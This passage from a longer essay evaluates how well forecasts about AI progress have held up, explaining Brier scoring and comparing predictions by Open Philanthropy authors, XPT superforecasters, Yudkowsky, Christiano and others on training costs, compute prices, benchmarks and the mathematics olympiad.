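In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam drew a different conclusion from the same month's evidence. He argued that METR's horizons come from tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier. He read OpenAI's data as showing that the length of real research tasks its systems could complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He used little data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so the two findings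 could both be right if the companies differ. They could also both be right if AI can speed up research considerably while still failing at long tasks.

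## Whether the reports improved calibration

Most forecasts in Open Philanthropy's reports concern 2036, 2070 or 2100, so nobody can tell yet whether they are right. Readers have tended to judge the reports on how open their reasoning is and how moderate they sound.

Neither transparency nor a careful tone guarantees good numbers. A report is transparent if readers can see how its author reached each figure. Cotra's was transparent enough for other people to find its largest error, in the rate of algorithmic progress, but the forecast was still wrong. Tone matters even less, because a writer who warns that AI "may pose serious risks in the coming decades" sounds careful but has made no claim that anyone could test for calibration. Calibration and accuracy depend on what happens, and measuring them requires a scoring rule and a set of questions with known answers.

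### Scoring a forecast

The usual rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a forecaster's record is the average over many such forecasts.

Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100, and three forecasters each predict every day's weather.

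| Forecasts | What happens | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | Rain on 50 days of 100 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 90% on 50 days, 10% on the other 50 | Rain on 45 of the first group and 5 of the second | Yes | 0.09 |
| 100% and 0% on those same days | The same | No | 0.10 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The third knows as much as the second but scores slightly worse because of overconfidence.

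Forecasters cannot build up a track record from a single forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose one forecaster gives an 18% chance of arrival by 2036, as Cotra did, and another gives 60%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.67 and 0.16 if it arrives by then, and 0.03 and 0.36 if it doesn't. One of them will look much better, but a reader who had trusted both equally should end up only 77% confident in the second forecaster if it arrives, or 67% confident in the first if it doesn't.

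Publishing a probability for every year doesn't make calibration easier to check, because a single arrival date settles all of them. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one people in the field now typically expect. If AI arrives that early, she will have been inaccurate, but she could still have been well calibrated, since outcomes fall in the earliest 10% of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probability distribution one time in ten. Telling calibration from luck takes many separate events. If someone's 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time in the long run, an observer needs about 80 of them to be reasonably sure that the forecaster is overconfident.

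### What the reports predicted that has come due

Carlsmith's forecast about catastrophe runs to 2070 and Davidson's growth report covers the whole century, so neither can be fully checked yet. Davidson's report on priors gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. The absence of AGI so far fits that estimate, but it also fits most rival forecasts. Roodman's is the only main report that tested its own calibration against history. He was admirably open in publishing the result, but his growth model did poorly, predicting too little output around the industrial revolution and too much since 1990.

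Cotra made the most predictions about the near future. Her spreadsheet puts the most expensive training run at $1 billion in 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes two earlier predictions from Cotra's draft, in which she called it "quite likely" that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Both look too high. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million in 2020, and forecasters writing two years later thought training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. But Cotra was also counting unreleased models, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much as published ones, so outsiders can't rule out a secret run of that size. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before.

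Hadshar compared her inputs with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 suggest that it trained on 25,000 chips for about 95 days, or 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $57 million at a dollar an hour. The same leak put the cost at $63 million, using a similar hourly price. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the forecast for 2024 was already too low before the tournament ended. The participants could not have known this, because OpenAI did not announce the model until the following March.

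Companies rarely disclose what they spend, so any check on the 2025 figure is approximate. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. If no secret run cost much more, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of two, which is good for a guess made five years ahead. The superforecasters' figure was too low by nearly the same factor even for a run that already existed. If costs doubled each year after GPT-4, the largest run of 2024 would have cost about $250 million, seven times their figure.

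Cotra did worse on the price of computing. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and two years later she raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. According to Hadshar, she gave three reasons. Her original reference chip had a successor two to three times as powerful, big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Taking the middle of each range gives

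2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

which accounts for almost the whole revision. None of the three errors was large, but all of them pointed the same way. The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the current value was already outside their 90% interval. Part of that gap came from the question, which asked about retail prices.

The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, though their question covered only image recognition. When Hadshar put their inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet, her median forecast moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years.

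The anchors themselves can now be partly tested. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it passed 10²⁸ FLOP, the median of the lifetime anchor, in about 2025. The world economy is not growing by 20–30% a year, so at least half of that anchor's range now looks wrong. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight, so this counts slightly in her favour. The next anchor's median is a thousand times higher, and it cannot be tested yet.

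### Forecasts of benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

Forecasts of AI systems' test scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts about transformative AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers whose conversations had influenced Karnofsky in 2016, commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. One question concerned MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best AI system then scored 6.9%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. On the last day of that month, Google reported a score of 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, predicting 57% when the best score was 67.5%.

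The tournament began around the time Google's result appeared, and its participants also underestimated AI. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

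| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models makes all four outcomes more likely, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause decided all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the figures. The result was therefore somewhere between a moderate surprise and an enormous one, and four related questions cannot narrow it down further.

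The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Adjusting all the forecasts toward faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

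Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The result mildly supports Cotra's decision to build her forecast on trends, though not her choice of any particular trend.

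The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answers. This is some of the best evidence for combining many views, as cluster thinking does. But combining views didn't prevent errors on AI, where both groups' medians were too low.

### What short-term accuracy says about the long term

Short-range accuracy in the tournament did not show Karnofsky and his staff whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared what each quarter thought about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A good record on other questions therefore lends little support to the superforecasters' low estimate for Carlsmith's scenario, or to higher estimates from people who were right about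 benchmarks.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with rewards for sharing the best points, left both sides' forecasts roughly unchanged. The specialists remained more pessimistic, particularly about AI.

Some of the long-range answers are also inconsistent, which can be checked without waiting for the outcomes. An event cannot be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100. Hadshar found that the experts' median gave a 16% chance of a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070, but only 10% by 2100. The superforecasters made a smaller error of the same kind, giving 3.75% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. Medians can be inconsistent when slightly different people answer each question, but a gap of six percentage points suggests that many experts made a new guess for each year. A report that computes every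 year from one model avoids this inconsistency, which is a real improvement on separate guesses, though its numbers can still be wrong.

Muehlhauser had looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy of how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He concluded that past exercises could teach him very little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. Even when he could tell whether a forecast had come true, he usually had no simple baseline to compare it with, so he could not say whether the forecaster had shown any skill. It was also unclear how closely old exercises resembled the forecasts a funder makes.

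The long reports of 2020 and 2021 mostly avoid the first two problems. In 2036, people will be able to look up Cotra's 18% and score it, though they may disagree about whether a given system counts as transformative. The reports made forecasts easier to check, but in 2026 it is still about ten years too early to tell whether the forecasts themselves are better.

### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants

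When Open Philanthropy's staff recommended a grant, they also often made small predictions that would resolve quickly, such as the chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year. Javier Prieto, who worked on the programme, analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). By March of that year, staff had made about 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them.

The staff's stated probabilities matched the outcomes fairly well, but their average Brier score was about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Forecasts can be well calibrated and still score like this, as with the first forecaster in the weather example. Either the staff could not tell likely successes from unlikely ones very well, or they chose questions that were hard to call, as grantmakers have reason to do when they want to learn something.

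Prieto warned that people usually scored their own predictions, and that the scored predictions were not a random sample. The study is still the only direct measurement of calibration inside the organisation that produced the reports. It covers predictions about grants, usually over a year or two, and does not compare people who wrote long reports with people who didn't. Citing it as evidence for Cotra's or Carlsmith's numbers means assuming that calibration carries over from grantees' milestones to the arrival of transformative AI, and there was no sign of a similar link in the tournament.

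### The essayists' record

Yudkowsky made fewer numerical forecasts than the report writers, but one of his has resolved. In a discussion with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI system would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put the chance of a gold medal by that year's contest below 8%. Treating these limits as exactly 16% and 8% allows a comparison with the tournament.

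| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score, given that it happened | Brier score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky deserves credit for the best forecast. He gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did and about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. But he also thought it would probably not happen, and one question is not enough to show that he is better calibrated in general.

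His other forecasts are harder to read. In 2017 he made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Nobody can collect on such a bet after losing the world, so Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around. People usually describe these as even odds. That ignores the 13 years in which Yudkowsky has the money. If he could earn 3% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $147, and he would break even when

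200 × (1 − p) = 147

which gives a probability of doom of about 27%. The bet is therefore weak evidence that he thought the chance was 50%, and he said at the time that it was not very serious.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* nonetheless used it, along with a half-joking tweet from December 2022 about whether newly conceived children would live to see kindergarten, to infer that Yudkowsky's median was 2028 to 2030. The commenter thought it would be wrong to reward people for making predictions only as jokes when others had written 100-page reports. To make the two forecasts comparable, the commenter guessed that Cotra's 2050 for transformative AI corresponded to about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. Yudkowsky's forecast would then prove better if such an AI arrived before 2037, and Cotra's if it arrived later. The commenter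 put the chance of arrival before 2037 at 55%, and so judged Yudkowsky very mildly ahead.

The comment doesn't explain where 2037 comes from, and the break-even date depends on how one measures error. If error is measured in years, the date is the midpoint between 2029 and 2056, which is late 2042. If error is measured as a ratio, the two forecasts are 9 and 36 years after 2020, and the break-even point is √(9 × 36) = 18 years after 2020, or 2038. An arrival in 2040 would be closer to Yudkowsky's forecast by the first measure and to Cotra's by the second. A proper scoring rule would settle this by using each person's whole distribution, but Yudkowsky has never published a distribution.

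He replied that "I don't know" is a better forecast than a string of false claims, and that this had been his main answer to Cotra. He had added that her date was too late, but only because people who hear that their estimate is invalid can fairly ask in which direction it is wrong. He also said he had long been telling people to stop trading dates like astrological signs.

On the olympiad, "I don't know" would have been the best forecast of all if it meant 50%, scoring 0.25. As a general policy it does badly. In a tournament with 40 questions about unusual events, of which four come true, saying 50% every time scores 0.25, while saying 10% every time scores 0.09 and requires knowing only that unusual events rarely happen. Yudkowsky could answer, correctly, that nobody has a comparable base rate for AGI, and add that he was declining to give a probability at all. But then his forecast has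 no score, and he can claim that it did better than hers only on the one point where he committed himself, that her forecast put AGI too late.

The commenter also objected that Yudkowsky had been selective, publicly attacking forecasts centred on 2050 but saying much less about prominent forecasts of AGI by 2027. The commenter argued that if the 2027 forecasts turn out to be too early, Cotra will deserve credit for pushing the other way. Yudkowsky answered that he had disliked the title of *AI 2027* because it would damage credibility when 2027 came, but had not expected a complaint to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that his team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had asked.

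Kokotajlo's record makes it harder to say which of the two forms did better. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story with no model behind it. He now thinks it held up pretty well, and its claims were specific enough for other people to check. Karnofsky's explicit probabilities held up less well. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and wrote that he would struggle to understand anyone who put it above 50%. By December 2025 his own estimate was above 50%. Changing his mind was reasonable, since new evidence had arrived, but the range of views he considered sensible in 2021 did not include the one he held four years later. He pointed out that very few people had made equally specific statements that now look better, and named Kokotajlo as one who had.

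More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports median forecasts of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from AI specialists, although only five specialists answered. The Forecasting Research Institute has planned a panel that repeatedly asks the same experts about AI progress, which could produce the long series of resolved forecasts that the reports lack.

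Private forecasts could also be used to assess calibration. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* heard that people close to Open Philanthropy had taken early dates seriously in 2018 but had kept this confidential, and wished that people in that position would publish hashes of their beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees both can confirm that they match, so a forecaster could keep a date secret in 2018 and still prove in 2030 what the forecast had been.
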